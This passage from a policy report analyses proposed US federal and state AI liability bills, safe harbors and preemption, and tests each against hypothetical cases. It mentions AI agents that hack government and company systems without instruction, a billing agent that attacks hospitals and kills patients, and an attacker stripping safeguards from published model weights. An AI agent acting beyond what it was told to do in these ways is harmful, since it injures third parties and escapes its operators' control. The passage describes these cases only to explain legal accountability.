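| ARCH Act | Yes, for catastrophes | Only if the hospitals count as critical infrastructure | Significant disruption of that infrastructure | Model bill, July 2026 |
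| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Mostly no | Possibly | A defect | Model bill, 2026 |

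## Federal proposals, and bills that would limit liability

In the hospital example, families in two states could get different results from the same accident, because each state writes its own liability law. Congress could set one rule for the whole country. Three federal proposals from 2025 and 2026 would make developers pay for more of the harm they cause. Other bills would limit developers' liability or stop states from passing their own liability laws.

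### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced S. 2937 in September 2025, citing the deaths of several teenagers who had used chatbots. The text, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, treats AI systems as products and lets injured people sue in federal court. It sets no threshold for computing power. A developer would be liable if the victim proved any of the following:

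- it failed to take reasonable care over the design
- it failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings
- the product did not live up to an explicit promise
- the product was "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when the developer sold or distributed it, and this caused the harm

Claims about careless design or warnings require fault. The claim about a defective condition requires only a defect, so the developer would have to pay even if it had "exercised all possible care". Vermont's H.792 has nearly the same claims but leaves out the strict liability claim.

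How strict the bill would be depends on an ambiguity in its drafting. A victim who blames a defective design must normally prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. There is an exception for "manifestly unreasonable" designs, but *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* (Leake & Andersson) points out that the bill does not define the term. The bill attaches the alternative-design requirement to the claim for careless design, but describes it in the language of the strict claim. If the requirement applies to both claims, the strict claim adds little, because victims would still have to show that the developer could have built something safer.

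In the hospital example, the developer had taken every known precaution, so the families would lose a claim for careless design. Few people would call a billing agent that attacks hospitals safe, so the families would have a good strict liability claim, but only if they did not have to describe a safer design. The bill also covers financial injury, so the hospitals could claim their $600 million.

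Every claim requires proof of proximate cause, but the bill lets a court infer that a defect caused the harm if such incidents ordinarily result from defects and other causes do not fully explain this one. This inference resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, but it is available only for claims of careless design, where a developer could still argue that it had been careful. It would not help the families in the pathogen case, because epidemics do not ordinarily result from defective software. The families could better rebut the argument that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation, because the strict liability claim covers foreseeable misuse.

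The bill does not mention punitive damages. It lets victims recover "damages, restitution, or other compensation", and a court could easily read that phrase as excluding punitive damages. The US Attorney General could seek civil penalties, but the bill sets no amount for them. Victims could still ask for punitive damages under state law, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

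If a catastrophe bankrupted the developer, or if a court had no power over the developer, victims could instead sue the companies that used its model. An American hospital that ran a downloaded Chinese model, for example, could owe whatever the Chinese company would have owed. This would give customers a reason to choose safer models, but it would also make them pay for harms from models they can do little to fix. The ARCH Act would exempt these customers.

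The AI LEAD Act would apply to harm from before it passed, which raises fairness and due process concerns, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. Applying liability to past harm compensates victims but cannot deter the conduct that caused it. BillTrack50 lists five sponsors and no action since the bill went to the Judiciary Committee on September 29, 2025.

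### Trahan's draft CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on October 7, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Members of Congress circulate discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that the draft is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

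That makes it the federal proposal closest to what Weil wants. He told Bloomberg that current law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something a person could be prosecuted for. Later in October, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026), he called for three changes to hold companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

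Trahan's draft resembles New York's A8833 in its focus on misconduct and on harm to outsiders. A8833 judges a model's conduct as if it were a person's. If Trahan's draft works the same way, the families in the hospital example would probably win without proving carelessness or a defect, but the families in the pathogen case might get nothing, because the model did what its user wanted.

Unless the draft separately changes the rules on causation and punitive damages, the ordinary ones would still apply.

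### Hawley and Murphy's hacking bill

On September 30, 2026, Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on AI agents that had broken into government websites and other companies' computers. Senators from both parties called there for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill by the next day.

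Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. That law generally requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent breaks into a computer nobody told it to attack. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) lists the new standards. A company or person operating an agent would be liable if they knew it would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

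The bill therefore requires fault. Hawley spoke of "reckless" design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), but the standard for developers looks more like negligence. Negligence is an unusually low standard for a crime, and Murphy says executives could go to prison. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified at the hearing, encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers instead.

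The bill fits the breach of Hugging Face better than the other proposals do. OpenAI had not sold the more capable model, and nobody reported a physical injury, but neither fact would matter under a hacking law. OpenAI knew its models could hack because it was testing how well they could do it. The parties would dispute whether its safeguards were reasonable. In the hospital example, the developer would owe nothing because its safeguards were as good as anyone knew how to make them. The bill would not apply to the pathogen case.

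Victims would have to show that the hacking caused their loss, which is often easier than showing what a chatbot contributed to a crime, because computers keep logs. The existing hacking law limits private plaintiffs to compensation and court orders, which excludes punitive damages. It also expressly bars suits over negligently designed software, and the bill would have to lift that bar before victims could benefit much from the new standard.

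Criminal penalties have one advantage over damages. The developer in Ramakrishnan's example cannot lose more than its $5 billion, but its executives could still go to prison after it went bankrupt. That threat gives them a reason to take reasonable precautions, though not to reduce the risk that remains once they have taken them.

### A dangerous model need not be defective

A dynamite manufacturer normally owes nothing if a stick explodes when it should and the blast throws a rock through a neighbor's roof, because the dynamite has no defect. The blaster has to pay, because blasting is abnormally dangerous however good the dynamite is. By contrast, a toaster that catches fire is defective even though making toast is an ordinary activity.

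A frontier model could cause harm because it is defective or because it is dangerous even when it works as intended. A billing agent that attacks hospitals seems defective. A model that answers every virology question well may be working as its developer intended, and a victim would have to persuade a court that it should have refused some of those questions. The ARCH Act would declare frontier development abnormally dangerous, so the victim of a large enough catastrophe could skip that argument.

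The Future of Life Institute's model products liability bill, the Frontier AI Product Liability Act, is meant to make defects easier to prove. It keeps a state's existing tests for defects and adds factors for courts to consider, including whether a person could realistically have controlled the model. The kind of control required depends on how independently the model works. A model that works interactively might need a person to approve each action, while one that works alone might need limits set in advance and a reliable way to stop it. A shutdown switch that nobody could use in time would not by itself clear the developer.

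The bill also lets a developer escape liability by proving that someone else substantially altered its model and that the alteration caused the harm. This defense does not cover changes that the developer should have known its release would make possible. In the pathogen example, Company B published its weights and the attacker stripped out the safeguards. Company B could not escape liability on that ground alone, because developers know that people do this.

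Victims would still have to prove causation, but they could collect from any developer, distributor or company using the model whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. The bill does not mention punitive damages, so a state's ordinary rules would apply. It also does not clearly remove the usual requirement that the manufacturer has sold or supplied the product, so the bill might not cover a model that escaped during internal testing. The ARCH Act covers training as well as release.

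| Proposal | What victims must prove, besides causation | Careful developer liable for the 40 hospital deaths? | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Carelessness, a broken promise or a defect | Probably, unless victims must describe a safer design | Not mentioned |
| Draft CLAIM Act | Not carelessness | Probably | Unclear |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Carelessness about hacking | No | Not under the existing hacking law |
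| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | A defect | Possibly | Left to state law |

### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced a bill on February 4, 2026 that would limit AI developers' liability for the worst accidents. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026), the developer of such a model would not be liable for "critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report on its website.

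According to PPC Land (2026), a critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The pathogen attack would qualify. The attack on the hospitals would also qualify if at least 60 patients were seriously injured in addition to the 40 who died.

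The shield would mostly benefit careless developers, because careful ones already have a good defense to a negligence claim. In the first example, a company could buy a $2 million safeguard that prevents $3 million of expected harm. If the accident it guards against would be a $1 billion critical harm, the shield would let the company leave out the safeguard and pay no damages, unless a court found that leaving it out was reckless.

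The threshold makes this worse because it could give developers a reason not to keep deaths below 100, whereas the ARCH Act's threshold gives them too strong a reason to do so. Suppose a careless developer's accident would kill 120 people, and a precaution would reduce that to 90 deaths, with few serious injuries. The developer is immune without the precaution. Taking it would remove that immunity, and the developer could then owe $900 million if it had been careless in some other way.

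The safety protocol has to cover testing, risk thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity, monitoring and the use of outside evaluators. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, and nobody has to audit the protocol. A developer could instead comply by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. Those alternatives require more than publishing a document, but the developer chooses which option to use.

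OpenAI testified for the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team warned of "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" that would not make anyone much safer, and the company said it supported approaches that reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. The bill addresses the patchwork by accepting European or federal standards, but its liability shield does not help with that problem, because people injured in other states could usually still sue under their own state's law.

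Anthropic opposed the bill. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said there was no reason to reduce AI companies' liability, and that 90% of Illinois residents in the group's poll opposed exempting them. A question about exempting companies from liability is likely to get that answer, so the poll is weak evidence of what residents think about the bill's details. Weil objected that companies need the threat of liability to make them worry about these risks. Elena Gurevich, a lawyer who specializes in AI, thought the bill would reduce responsibility to "compliance rituals". Charlie Bullock of LawAI suggested requiring insurance instead, so that insurers would try to estimate the size of the risks.

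By mid-April Cunningham had largely given up on the shield, writing that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief for developers. PPC Land's history of the bill ends with a committee deadline of April 24, 2026. Unless it passes, the bill will lapse when the legislature's two-year term ends in January 2027.

### What a safe harbor has to require

SB 3444 is a safe harbor, a rule that protects companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. A better safe harbor could encourage investment in safety, because under negligence a developer has to guess what a jury will consider reasonable. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion would pay for the advanced safety regime only if it expected a better than 60% chance that a jury would consider it reasonable. A law that guaranteed protection to any developer with that regime would remove that uncertainty.

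But the protection is worth no more to a developer than the damages it would otherwise pay. The table below uses the costs and risks from Ramakrishnan's example, in which a catastrophe does $200 billion of harm, and adds a developer with $100 billion to lose. It assumes that strict liability applies outside the safe harbor and that publishing safety documents costs $1 million. Each entry gives the regime the developer would choose and its total expected cost.

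| Rule | Developer with $5 billion | Developer with $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No safe harbor | Basic, $60 million | Comprehensive, $300 million |
| Protection for the advanced regime | Advanced, $50 million | Advanced, $50 million |
| Protection for the comprehensive regime | Basic, $60 million | Comprehensive, $200 million |
| Protection for publishing documents | None, $1 million | None, $1 million |

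Protecting the advanced regime makes the smaller developer more careful, cutting the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, but makes the larger developer less careful, raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.5%. Protection for publishing documents produces the worst result with both developers, a 2% chance of catastrophe. If courts considered it reckless to have no safety measures, both developers would adopt the basic regime, for a total of $11 million.

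A safe harbor depends on officials setting a high standard and raising it as safety research improves, which requires expertise Weil doubts they have. It makes the most sense for developers that could not pay for a catastrophe anyway, and the least for the richest companies, which have the most to lose without its protection.

Weaker rewards for following safety rules carry less risk, because a court can still consider whether the rules were good enough. Under the AI LEAD Act, violating a safety regulation would make a product defective with respect to the risks the regulation addresses. Complying would count in the developer's favor but wouldn't settle the case. The presumption in Vermont's H.792 works similarly, because the victim can rebut it.

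The RISE Act of 2025 would create a federal safe harbor for AI developers when professionals such as doctors make errors while using their products. According to the text on congress.wiki, it would block state claims over those errors, except claims involving fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work.

### How Congress could void state liability law

Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject. Lawyers call this preemption. Since tort law is mostly state law, a broad federal ban on state AI laws could eliminate claims against developers without replacing them.

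Whether a federal AI law would block state liability claims would depend on its wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst while a surgeon was using it to open Charles Riegel's artery. Federal law barred states from imposing their own safety "requirements" on medical devices, and the Supreme Court held that these included liability for negligence and strict liability, so Riegel's claims were barred. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a boat's propeller killed a woman who had fallen overboard. Federal law barred any state "law or regulation" on boat equipment that differed from the federal rules, but the Court let her husband sue, partly because Congress had added a clause preserving such claims.

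In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. According to an analysis published by the Senate Commerce Committee, the ban could have blocked lawsuits over people killed by self-driving cars or by mistaken AI diagnoses, because the Supreme Court treats liability under state law as a form of regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a narrower proposal in June 2026, the draft Great American AI Act. It would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and accept outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*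 (2026). Companies that broke these rules would face civil penalties, which normally go to the government rather than to victims.

The ARCH Act would probably not survive that wording, because it singles out the development and training of frontier models. Ordinary negligence law probably would, because it applies to everyone. The outcome is less clear if a judge uses the common law to hold that training frontier models is abnormally dangerous. The developer would argue that the ruling creates a new rule aimed at AI development, while the plaintiff would argue that it only applies existing law to new facts.

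Massachusetts progressives objected to the draft's freeze on state laws, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to pass because some companies and members of Congress opposed it.

Two Senate drafts would combine preemption with a federal duty of care:

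- Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, from March 2026, would move toward products liability and override some state laws. It would let states give people more protection, and Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) thinks it may leave considerable room for state laws that are not specific to AI.
- A draft that senators were negotiating in September 2026 would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.

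A duty of care helps victims only if they can sue when a company breaches it. If federal officials alone could enforce the duty, victims might lose their state claims and get nothing in exchange.

The White House has taken positions that are hard to reconcile. In its March 2026 framework, it asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. According to The Fulcrum, it also opposed holding developers responsible when other people misuse their tools, and warned against open-ended liability. But in September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". He and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. Their argument depends on keeping existing liability law, most of which is state law.

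### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. None of these preemption proposals had become law before the election, so the states remain free to pass liability bills. Bills from the outgoing Congress, including the AI LEAD Act and the hacking bill, lapse in January, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. Durbin is retiring from the Senate, so the AI LEAD Act will need a new lead sponsor.

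Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely but would still need President Trump's signature. A ban on state laws now looks more likely to pass if it gives victims something in return. Trahan, who will be in the House majority, has drafted both parts of such a bargain, a three-year freeze on state laws and the CLAIM Act. If Congress passed both, one federal rule of strict liability would cover harm by AI agents in every state. If it passed only the freeze, states could not adopt the ARCH Act until the freeze ended, and victims would have to rely on whatever general tort law survived.
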